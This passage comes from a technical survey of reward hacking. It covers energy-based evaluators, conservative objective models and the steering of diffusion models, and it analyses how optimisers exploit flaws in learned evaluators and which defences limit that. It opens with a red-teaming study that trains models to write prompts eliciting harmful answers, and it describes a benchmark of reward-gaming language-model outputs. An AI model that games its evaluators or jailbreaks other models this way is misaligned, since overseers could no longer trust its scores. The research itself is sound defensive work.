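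The closest experiment to such a test used a noisy reward. Liu and colleagues trained models to write prompts that make other models produce harmful answers. FlowRL failed to converge. GFlowRL's attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method. But random noise is different from a flaw that consistently rewards the same bad answer. In addition, automatic classifiers judged whether the attacks had worked, so an attack that only fooled the classifier would have counted as a success.

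In theory, FlowRL and GFlowRL would offer little protection against a consistent flaw in the reward. If a cheat and an honest solution earn the same reward, the target keeps them in roughly the base model's proportions. But if the cheat scores even slightly higher, the low temperature greatly amplifies the difference. With FlowRL's setting of 15 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a lead of 0.01 in the rescaled reward multiplies the cheat's odds relative to the honest solution by exp(150). A model that reached this target would cheat almost every time, as a maximiser would.

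EBFT has no separate reward model or test suite to exploit, and its target limits how often each kind of answer should appear. But the target also includes the mistakes in the reference answers. If one reference program in ten has a security flaw, a model that matches the references perfectly will write flawed programs just as often. The features are also a proxy, since two texts can have similar features even if only one is correct. Jelassi and colleagues suspect that their features are rich enough to make matching them nearly equivalent to matching the texts, but haven't proved it. Replacing the frozen network's trained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly.

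The coding benchmarks are some evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the features, because they run programs against tests that EBFT never used in training. Accuracy rose as the feature-matching loss fell. On raw Python code, accuracy eventually levelled off while the loss kept falling, but it didn't show the decline that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models. However, training made only two passes through the data and used continuations of only eight tokens, so the model had little opportunity to develop an elaborate exploit.

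## Training the evaluator as an energy function

Sampling, constraints and KL penalties limit how strongly a system optimises its proxy. A designer can also try to improve the proxy itself by training the evaluator on outputs it would wrongly score as good. Contrastive training does this by lowering the energy of good examples and raising the energy of bad examples that currently have low energy.

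### Filling in false valleys

Suppose a network computes an energy E(y), and an output's probability is proportional to exp(−E(y)). Training tries to make a set of good examples as probable as possible. As Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show, the slope of the loss is then

(average slope of E over the good examples) − (average slope of E over the model's own samples).

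Moving the weights against this slope lowers the energy of the good examples and raises the energy of the samples. The two averages cancel once the samples match the good examples.

An output whose energy is wrongly low appears often among the samples, so training corrects the most heavily sampled errors first. In the three-answer example, the energies are −1, −2 and, for the exploit, −8. Suppose the good examples are split evenly between the first two answers. With a temperature of 1, no base model and a step size of 1, each update lowers an answer's energy by its share of the good examples minus its share of the samples. The first update raises the exploit's energy from −8 to about −7 and lowers the second answer's from −2 to about −2.5. Over five updates, the exploit's share of the samples falls from 99.7% to 98.5%, 93.8%, 78.8%, 53.8% and 35.0%.

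This energy measures how common an answer is among the examples, not how good it is. Training would continue until the first two answers had equal energy, even though the second is worth twice as much. An evaluator that ranks good answers also needs information about their quality.

Drawing proper samples from the model is slow. A common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from real examples and takes a few noisy steps toward lower energy. Noise contrastive estimation instead takes its bad examples from a fixed source. Dai and Du warn that these should resemble the good examples, because a network that can easily distinguish the two learns little. An exploit is by definition hard for the evaluator to distinguish from a good answer, so training on random bad examples is unlikely to help much against exploits.

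False valleys can form even when the examples are correct. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on points from a circle. With two training points, the model memorised them. With nine, it also developed low-energy points that matched none of the data, and with 1,000 the low energies formed a continuous valley. An evaluator trained on too little data may therefore contain exploits that no designer or annotator put there.

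### An energy function over scores

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small energy function to an existing reward model. An ordinary reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, e, and then into a single score. The add-on takes e together with any possible score r, and computes an energy E(e, r) that is low when the score suits the response. This gives a probability distribution over scores:

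p(r | e) ∝ exp(−E(e, r)).

The distribution can be narrow when similar responses receive similar scores, and wide when they don't.

Preference data usually record only which of two responses people preferred, so Lochab and Zhang use the reward model's own scores as training targets. They first discard the pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people liked less, which removes about 25% of the data. To allow for errors in the remaining scores, they add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1. As wrong examples, they use 768 other scores for each response, drawn from a bell curve around the original score with a standard deviation of 3.5.

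To use the evaluator, the program starts from the reward model's score if it lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random point in that range. It then takes up to 50 steps downhill and returns the score with the lowest energy. In one example, a prompt asked for a speech explaining why one gender is superior. The reward model scored a polite refusal at 7.10 and a speech arguing the case at 10.59. After refinement, the scores were 6.46 and 0.49.

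It isn't obvious why this should work. The reward model computes its score from the same numbers that the add-on receives, and the random changes are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so an add-on that fitted its training data perfectly would return every score unchanged. The improvement must come from an imperfect fit or an imperfect search. For instance, a small network may smooth out erratic scores, and the random restart doesn't use extreme ones. The smallest reward model's scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so if they followed a bell curve, the restart would apply to about 40% of responses. Capping the scores to a similar range would be a useful comparison.

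Lochab and Zhang tested the add-on on two benchmarks that measure how often an evaluator ranks the better response first.

| Reward model | RMB, before → after | RewardBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million parameters | 42.7% → 46.0% | 55.1% → 56.2% |
| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.8% → 41.1% | 58.2% → 59.1% |
| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.1% → 42.6% | 57.0% → 58.2% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.7% → 66.9% | 93.1% → 93.4% |

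The largest gain was on pairs that tested harmlessness, where the smallest model improved from 52.1% to 58.1%. The same model got worse at judging ordinary chat, falling from 81.0% to 78.2%. The add-on made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, which was by far the most accurate of the four.

They also used the smallest evaluator to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold score. At every strength of KL penalty, the add-on led to a higher peak gold score than the original reward model or any of three ways of combining several reward models. The gold score also started to fall later, though it eventually fell with every method. Under a relatively strong penalty, the differences were small.

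The delay in the decline is weak evidence by itself, since anything that slows the optimisation will delay gaming. The higher peak is better evidence because it suggests the refined scores were a more accurate guide. But the method contrasts plausible and implausible scores only for ordinary responses. Training did not include a search for responses that would fool the evaluator, so it isn't surprising that the language model still found some.

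### A unique best fit

Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, learn from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats T · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) as the reward for a response y, where p is the model in training and p₀ is the base model. If this quantity equals the true reward plus a constant, the model has reached the tilted distribution.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, argue that DPO may never get there. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

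1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Suppose people compare only the first two answers in the three-answer example and prefer the second 73% of the time. The best fit gives the second answer a reward one point higher than the first. The third answer could have a reward of 0 or 8 without affecting the fit.

Hong and colleagues instead model the probability that people would prefer an answer to every other possible answer:

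p(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. With true values of 1, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 24%, 67% and 9%. Every answer now affects the fit, so only one set of rewards fits best, apart from an added constant.

It is impossible to compare a response with every possible text, so Hong and colleagues contrast each preferred response with the rejected one and with several responses to unrelated prompts, which require no extra data collection. The approximation error approaches zero as the number of contrasting responses grows. Their method, presented at ICML 2025, did better than DPO on public benchmarks.

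This argument is about fitting preferences and doesn't show that the result is harder to game. If people tend to prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the unique best fit will give that answer a high reward. The extra examples are also easy to reject. Learning to reject a response about gardening to a question about tax law teaches the model little about recognizing a plausible but false answer on tax law.

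### Designs that fool a learned model

Engineers and chemists often have records of past experiments but can't afford many new ones. They can train a model f to predict the measured value of a design, such as a molecule or a material, and then alter a design step by step to raise the prediction. The basic method only maximises the prediction at the time of use, with no base model to keep the designs realistic. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025) warn that the search can exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar designs, a problem they call "objective hacking (reward hacking)".

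Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model against its own optimiser. During training, the program takes known designs and alters each one for 50 steps in whatever direction raises the current prediction. The model then learns to minimise

½ · average (f(x) − y)² + α · (average f of the altered designs − average f of the known designs),

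where y is the measured value of a known design x. The first part is ordinary prediction error. The second lowers the predictions for designs that the search has found and raises those for known designs. The program adjusts α automatically, like the multiplier in Safe RLHF, to keep the gap between the two averages below a limit.

Trabucco and colleagues tried this on seven tasks, each time producing 128 designs. With an ordinary model, the true value of the designs could rise at first but soon fell as the search took more steps, while the conservative model's designs held their value much better. When they counted only the best of the 128 designs, the conservative model had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for an ordinary model and 0.852 for the next best method. That measure suits a laboratory that can test all 128. The median design shows what a user would typically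 get from testing one. These are the medians for the four tasks in which designs can vary continuously:

| Task | Best known design | Ordinary model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of a D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

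On the robot tasks, the ordinary model's typical design was far worse than the best known one. The conservative model avoided most of that loss for the two robot bodies but less than a third of it for the hopping robot's controller, and its typical design wasn't clearly better than the best known one on any of the three tasks. On superconductors, searching with the ordinary model found real improvements, and the conservative model did worse. The training penalty applies whether or not an altered design is actually bad, so it can lower correct predictions along with inflated ones. The superconductor result is somewhat uncertain because another learned model scored the designs in place of laboratory tests.

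### The same model with the sign changed

Trabucco and colleagues presented their method as a way to predict values cautiously. Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, show that it is also a way to train an energy function. If E(x) = −f(x), the second part of the loss becomes

α · (average E of the known designs − average E of the altered designs).

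Minimising this loss lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of examples reached by a short downhill search starting from the real ones. This is contrastive divergence, except that the search adds no noise and so moves towards local minima of the energy.

Beckham and Pal therefore replaced the search with Langevin dynamics, the noisy procedure that COLD uses for text, so that the program samples designs with probability proportional to exp(f(x)). (They describe the probability as proportional to the predicted reward itself, but their formulas give the exponential.)

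Beckham and Pal tested the change on points in a plane, where valid designs lie on a spiral and the reward is highest near its centre. The original method produced clusters of similar points, and the noisy version produced more varied points. But no value of α they tried produced points that were both on the spiral and close to the centre. They attribute this to using one function, E, to measure both how realistic a design is and how valuable it is.

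Their solution was to train two networks and sample from

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(w · f(x)),

where p₀ describes realistic designs and w sets the weight of the reward. This is the tilted distribution with a temperature of 1/w. At moderate values of w, most of the samples lay on the part of the spiral nearest the centre. The improvement thus came from giving the reward a separate base model, and noise alone wasn't enough. The evidence consists of plots of a toy problem, so it doesn't show how much either change would reduce gaming in the design of real molecules or materials.

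### Beyond the reach of training

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their model doesn't on average overestimate the quality of the designs reached by the training search. They use the same 50 steps to find a final design, so that the search stays where the model was trained to make conservative predictions. The protection depends partly on limiting the optimiser. A longer search, or one that starts elsewhere or makes larger jumps, might reach designs for which training hasn't corrected the model's predictions.

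*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that the altered designs represent only "a local sub-region" of the unfamiliar ones. Its alternative, which needs no wrong examples, penalises a model if small changes to its weights would greatly change its predictions. The theory is that such a model is more likely to be badly wrong about unfamiliar designs. Adding this penalty to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%.

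For language models, researchers can collect exploits directly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that games the evaluator, and found severe failures on some of the 13 kinds of gaming. It then used a few such pairs to find patterns in a reward model's internal representation associated with gaming, and removed their influence on the score. This made the reward models more robust without retraining, but someone first has to find and label examples of gaming.

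Contrastive training can cover more behaviour if it is repeated as the system changes. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which learns an energy function to steer a language model whose weights are inaccessible. Training lowers the energy of wanted responses and raises the energy of responses from earlier versions of the steered system. If one of those versions had found an exploit, the next round could raise the energy of responses that use it. Each round still needs reliable examples of good responses.

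## Steering image generators with a classifier or a learned evaluator

Even a carefully trained evaluator has flaws, and whether a system exploits them depends partly on how it searches. Image generators are useful for studying this because researchers have combined similar evaluators with the same frozen models in several ways. Some methods follow the evaluator's gradient, some search for the highest score, and others sample from the tilted distribution.

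### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program mixes real pictures with varying amounts of random noise. If x₀ is a picture and ε is noise drawn from a standard bell curve, the noisy picture at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t is 1 for a clean picture and almost 0 for pure noise. A network sees x_t and learns to predict ε. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.

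This process moves the picture through an energy landscape, where a noisy picture has energy −log p(x_t), so more probable pictures have lower energy. The predicted noise, divided by √(1 − a_t), approximates the gradient of this energy, so removing it moves the picture toward lower energy. The fresh noise makes the program sample instead of settling at a minimum, as in the Langevin dynamics that COLD uses for text. The landscape is smooth at first and gains detail as the noise decreases.

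### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with an image classifier. They trained it on noisy pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, to estimate p(y | x_t), the probability that x_t shows class y. At each step the diffusion model proposes a bell curve for the next picture, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean to

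μ + s · Σ · (slope of log p(y | x_t)),

where the scale s sets the strength of the classifier. This corresponds to adding two energies:

E(x) = −log p₀(x) − s · log p(y | x).

The target is the base model's distribution tilted by the classifier, with the classifier's log-probability for class y as the reward and a temperature of 1/s, where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, by Bayes' rule, this is the base model's distribution over images of class y. The search happens during generation, and the weights of both networks stay fixed.

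A one-dimensional example shows what the scale does. Let the base model produce numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the classifier's log-probability be −(x − 3)²/2, which is highest at 3. Leaving out constants, the total energy is

x²/2 + s(x − 3)²/2.

The tilted distribution is then a bell curve with mean 3s/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s). Its mean is 1.5 at s = 1 and 2.5 at s = 5. Minimising the classifier's energy alone gives 3, a value the base model exceeds about once in 740 draws.

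Guidance reaches this target only approximately. The formula for each step treats the classifier's log-probability as linear over the width of the step, which causes little error when the steps are small. A bigger discrepancy arises at noisy steps when s isn't 1, because guidance tilts the distribution of noisy pictures directly, while an exact method would tilt the distribution of finished pictures and then add noise. In the example, even with perfect slopes and tiny steps, the mean of the guided samples is 3(1 − 2⁻ˢ).

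| Scale s | Tilted distribution: mean (standard deviation) | Guided samples: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 (0.71) | 1.50 (0.71) |
| 5 | 2.50 (0.41) | 2.91 (0.33) |
| 10 | 2.73 (0.30) | 3.00 (0.23) |
| Pure minimisation of the classifier's energy | 3.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |

At s = 5, guidance produces the mean that the tilted distribution would have at s = 31. Guidance is therefore much closer to pure maximisation than the tilted distribution at s = 5 would be, and the base model restrains it less.

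Dhariwal and Nichol found that they needed a large scale to guide a diffusion model that didn't receive class labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class. Raising the scale pushed the probability to nearly 100% and made the pictures look right, so optimising the proxy harder improved the true objective, at least as judged by eye. In theory a scale of 1 should have been enough, so the classifier's slopes were probably inaccurate.

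They also measured the pictures' Fréchet inception distance (FID), precision and recall. FID compares generated and real pictures using the internal features of Inception, an image-recognition network. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Model and guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
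|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels, no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels, scale 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels, scale 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels, scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels, scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance makes pictures more typical of their class but less varied, just as a higher scale narrows the distribution in the example. This loss of variety isn't necessarily specification gaming, since a user who wants one good picture may not mind it.

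### Is guidance an attack on the classifier?

People can fool an image classifier by changing a picture slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of a wrong label. Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance takes the same kind of step. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's contribution the "adversarial gradient". FID and the Inception score, two common measures of image quality, also rely on an image-recognition network. Guided pictures might therefore score well because they contain patterns that fool such networks, without looking any better to people.

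To find out whether the gains depended on a classifier, Ho and Salimans removed it. They trained a single diffusion network and hid the class label c from it some of the time, so that it could predict noise with or without the label. Their method, classifier-free guidance, replaces the ordinary prediction with

(1 + w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t),

which exaggerates the difference that the label makes. It produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety, so guidance can improve these measures without following any classifier's slope. This doesn't rule out that some of the pictures made with a classifier had benefited from fooling the measuring network.

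If the network's predictions were perfect, classifier-free guidance would be equivalent to using a classifier derived from the diffusion model by Bayes' rule, but real predictions are not exact slopes of any energy function. The rises and falls of an energy function cancel along any closed path, and training does not guarantee this for the network's predictions. Ho and Salimans therefore note that the guided direction is generally not the slope of any function. Energy explains why the method should work, but the method does not minimise or sample from any particular energy function.

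### Training a classifier to have better slopes

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, kept the classifier and tried to improve it. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to give the right label but doesn't directly constrain its gradients, which guidance depends on. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore have completely different gradients.

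Their remedy resembles the conservative models in the previous section, which Trabucco and colleagues trained against their own optimiser. A program alters each noisy training picture in up to seven small steps, stopping as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. The classifier then learns to give the altered picture its correct label. Following such a classifier's slope tends to produce changes that people recognise as features of the class, instead of meaningless speckle.

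On ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the robust classifier lowered the FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same class and random numbers. Most people who had a preference favoured the robust classifier in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 31.5%. The margin was narrower across the 5,018 individual answers, of which 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. In the remaining answers, people saw no difference.

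The survey is better evidence than the FID because patterns that fool a recognition network are unlikely to impress people. Of the four guidance scales that Kawar and colleagues tried, the best was 1, the only scale at which the theory is exact. For the ordinary classifier, the best scale was 0.5.

### Current practice

Classifier slopes are slow to compute because the program has to work backwards through the classifier at every step. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) gives this as a reason to avoid them. Classifier-free guidance, which is still in use, needs two predictions at each step, one with the text prompt and one without it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts 200 network evaluations for a picture made in 100 steps.

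Users often want something more specific, such as a more attractive picture or exactly four apples, so researchers add a learned evaluator. They can use it to fine-tune the generator, but *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that developers have to repeat the training for every model, reward and version. Using the evaluator to steer the generator at inference time avoids this repeated training but makes each picture slower to produce.

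Most evaluators are trained only on clean pictures. To use one during generation, a program estimates the finished picture from the noisy one and scores the estimate. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that this makes guidance more sensitive to misleading slopes.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM. Both steer the generator with an energy based on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, unsteered Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 45.3%. Universal Guidance lowered this to 40.4% and FreeDoM to 38.2%. But on prompts for unusual combinations of objects, graded by GPT-4o, Universal Guidance raised the score from 37.0 to 43.3 and FreeDoM raised it to 49.4. The energy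 evidently captured only some of what users wanted, and missed things such as where the objects should be.

### Searching for the best noise

If the weights of a diffusion model are fixed, the picture depends only on the prompt and the random noise. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, therefore treat the noise as something to optimise. Write M(z) for the picture that the model makes from noise z. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly takes the step

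z ← z + η · (slope of r(M(z))),

where r is the evaluator's reward and η the step size. Tang and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small step raises the average reward, or leaves it unchanged where the slope is zero, as long as the reward varies smoothly with the noise.

This is maximisation at the time of use. The base model still turns the noise into a picture, but no energy term discourages unlikely pictures. Tang and colleagues found that the basic method sometimes produced high-scoring pictures unlike anything the base model would normally make, which they called "out-of-distribution reward hacking". To counter this, they added a term that keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise.

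This safeguard did not prevent the problem. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran direct noise optimisation with it, using the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and an evaluator called Aesthetic Score, and got a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. In other tests, rewarding darkness produced almost completely black pictures, one of which left out the white cat the prompt asked for, and rewarding small file size produced nearly blank ones.

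Aesthetic Score measures how attractive a picture is, regardless of the prompt. If a user asks for an attractive fly, the total energy should be the sum of the evaluator's energy, which favours attractive pictures, and the base model's, which favours pictures of a fly. Direct noise optimisation optimises only the evaluator's score, so it can lose parts of the request that the evaluator doesn't measure, such as the fly.

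### Why limiting the noise is not enough

Zhai and colleagues argue that a small change in the noise can cause a large change in the picture. They prove this for a simple process that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. After many steps, two starting values z₁ and z₂ lead to distributions whose KL divergence is about

(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²).

With σ = 1 and θ = 100, starting values 0.1 apart give a divergence of about 50 nats. A neural network is far more complicated, but the example shows that limiting the noise doesn't by itself limit the change in the output.

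A second difficulty, which doesn't depend on magnification, is that noise can look perfectly random and still be extremely unusual in the one respect that matters. Suppose the noise consists of 10,000 numbers, and changing one of them from 0 to 3 produces the exploit. The squared length of such noise is normally about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141, and the change adds only 9, so a check on the overall length would not detect it. Searching ordinary-looking noise for the highest score is like best-of-n with an enormous n, and it can find exploits that the base model would almost never produce by chance.

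### Penalising drift in the pictures

MIRA, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, searches over the noise in the same way but adds a penalty on the pictures. Ideally it would minimise

−r(x₀) + β · KL(pictures from the altered noise, pictures from the original noise).

This adds an energy for departing from the base model's behaviour to the evaluator's energy. The KL divergence is impossible to calculate for images, so the program minimises a substitute:

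−r(x₀) + β (S₀ − S).

S is the sum of the squared sizes of the diffusion model's slopes over all the steps, weighted by the amount of noise, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty as an approximate upper bound on the divergence. However, the program calculates S₀ once and holds it fixed, so the penalty falls as S grows, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the penalty is smallest when the noise is unchanged. The penalty can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether MIRA keeps pictures close to the base model.

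Zhai and colleagues measured the distance separately with CMMD, which compares two collections of pictures. Their reference was 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion v1.5 pictures of 45 kinds of animal. The distance was 0.281 for direct noise optimisation and 0.063 for MIRA.

They also asked GPT-4o to compare each method's pictures with unsteered ones. In the table, a win rate below 50% means steering made the pictures worse.

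| Method | Aesthetic Score | Win rate | Brightness | Win rate | Darkness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.367 | – | −0.123 | – | 0.087 | – |
| Best of 50 samples | 6.111 | 55.6% | 0.105 | 75.6% | 0.353 | 61.1% |
| Direct noise optimisation | 9.044 | 42.2% | 0.945 | 75.6% | 1.044 | 66.7% |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 60.0% | 0.805 | 91.1% | 0.894 | 88.9% |

Direct noise optimisation got by far the highest Aesthetic Score, but GPT-4o usually preferred the unoptimised pictures, which is a clear case of specification gaming. MIRA avoided this but raised the score very little, so part of its advantage may come from optimising less. Stopping direct noise optimisation at a score of 5.646 would have been a useful comparison. The brightness and darkness results are more impressive, because MIRA achieved more than 80% of direct noise optimisation's gain in reward and won far more often.

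GPT-4o's instructions were to prefer natural lighting and avoid pictures that were oversaturated, extremely sharp, or completely black or white. This somewhat favoured MIRA, because those are the typical faults of direct noise optimisation. A study with 100 volunteers is more convincing. The volunteers chose which picture they would rather receive for a given prompt, and a tie counted as half a win. MIRA won 80.3% of comparisons with direct noise optimisation on Stable Diffusion v1.5, but only 55.75% on the larger SDXL.

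The smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that larger models need less protection, because the SDXL study also used different prompts and a different evaluator. It replaced Aesthetic Score with HPSv2, which was trained on people's preferences between pictures for the same prompt. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so a generator has less to gain from ignoring it.

### Particle methods

A program can generate several pictures at once and keep the promising ones, instead of pushing one picture towards a higher score. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues call their version Feynman–Kac steering in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025). At a few points during generation, the program estimates how each unfinished picture, or particle, will turn out and scores the estimate. It then resamples the particles at random, so that high-scoring ones tend to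 be copied and low-scoring ones dropped.

The weights from each round of selection multiply to exp(λ r(x₀)) over the whole run, so with enough particles the finished images follow the tilted distribution with a temperature of 1/λ. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) writes the same target as the base probability times exp(−λU(x)) and calls U a "reward function", even though lower values of U are better.

DAS (diffusion alignment as sampling) also moves each particle along the evaluator's slope, and the particle weights correct the resulting bias. λ starts at zero and rises as the noise decreases, so the evaluator has little influence while its estimates are unreliable. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains that the weighted particles approach the tilted distribution as their number grows.

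Singhal and colleagues compared several ways of using the same evaluator, ImageReward, with Stable Diffusion v1.5. ImageReward is the proxy, and GenEval independently checks whether pictures match their prompts.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.187 | 0.44 | 2.4 s |
| Following the evaluator's slope | 0.668 | 0.45 | 20 s |
| Best of 4 samples | 0.737 | 0.52 | – |
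| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 8.1 s |
| Feynman–Kac steering and slope | 1.290 | 0.56 | 55 s |

Following the evaluator's gradient and choosing the best of four samples raised the proxy score by similar amounts, but only choosing the best of four clearly improved the GenEval score. The two scores come from different sets of prompts, so the comparison is somewhat rough. Still, it suggests that much of the proxy gain from following the gradient did not reflect better images. Selecting among ordinary samples gives fewer opportunities to produce patterns that raise the evaluator's score without improving the image.

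The tilted distribution itself provides little of the protection against exploits. Singhal and colleagues set λ to 10, so one extra point of reward multiplies a picture's odds by about 22,000. At such a low temperature, the base model would do little to prevent an exploit with a higher score. The protection comes mainly from using only four particles, because each round of selection can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most four. Repeated selection weakens this guarantee, as repeated use of a quantiliser does. Over five rounds the limit is 4⁵, or 1,024, compared with four for a single choice among four finished pictures.

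Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as each of several sampling methods and asked GPT-4o to compare the results on the 45 animal prompts.

| Opponent | MIRA's win rate: aesthetics | Darkness | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 8 particles | 37.8% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 57.8% | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| Best of 50 samples | 53.3% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

On aesthetics, DAS beat MIRA on 28 of the 45 prompts. That is too few prompts to be sure which is better, but it shows that a sampling method can compete without MIRA's penalty. MIRA did much better at making pictures dark or bright. The base model seldom makes very dark or bright pictures, so sampling methods have few good candidates, while a method that follows the gradient can create them.

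Sampling does not rule out exploits either. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that methods which sample from the tilted distribution and methods which maximise it both work directly on pixels or on a compressed version of the picture, where a meaningless change in the noise can raise the evaluator's score. The paper instead adjusts the numerical representation of an empty text prompt.

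### Newer search methods

TRAILMIX, a method by Gourabathina and colleagues, adjusts the strength of particle steering to each prompt. The designer sets a target for the average reward, and the program uses the smallest λ that reaches it. Khalifa and colleagues used the same principle to make half of all biographies about women. The evaluator has less influence on easy prompts because they need little steering. TRAILMIX also previews each particle's final picture with a few coarse denoising steps, which makes the intermediate scores more reliable.

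All the methods in the next table used ImageReward. Separate models did the GenEval scoring.

| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.3% | 54.0% |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 53.0% | 61.4% |
| Best of 4 samples | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Best of 8 samples | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 56.3% | 69.4% |

Feynman–Kac steering did slightly worse here than drawing four independent samples and keeping the best, whereas Singhal and colleagues had found it slightly better. Any advantage it has over this much simpler method is evidently small. TRAILMIX matched the best of eight samples while running the diffusion network 42% fewer times, though it ran the evaluator more often.

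GenEval scores generally kept rising as the number of particles grew from 4 to 64, for TRAILMIX and for the two simpler methods. Within this range, there was no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw in language models. Despite its target reward, TRAILMIX returns the highest-scoring picture after the last round, which brings back some of the optimization pressure that the smaller λ removed.

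*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) returns to optimising the initial noise, but without using the evaluator's slope. It searches only over the coarse patterns in the noise, which largely determine a picture's composition, and freezes the fine detail, where changes have almost no visible effect. In each round, it draws candidates from a bell curve, generates a finished picture from each, scores the pictures, and shifts the bell curve towards the best candidates.

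Ye and colleagues argue that this blocks reward hacking, because methods such as direct noise optimisation raise the score with fine patterns that people can't see. The argument is plausible for such exploits, but an all-black picture or a missing fly is a coarse change that a search over coarse patterns could still find. The program also doesn't penalise drift from the base model, so its protection depends on the evaluator having no large-scale flaws, or on the search ending before it finds them.

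### Known exploits in training

Image generators also exploit evaluators during training. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liang and colleagues tested rewards for beauty, human preference and agreement with the prompt. In every setting, the models learned to produce unrealistic visual artifacts that scored highly. Yan, Peng and colleagues, in *Explore or Converge?* (2026), attribute part of the problem to giving every denoising step the same final reward, including early steps that have little to do with the finished picture.

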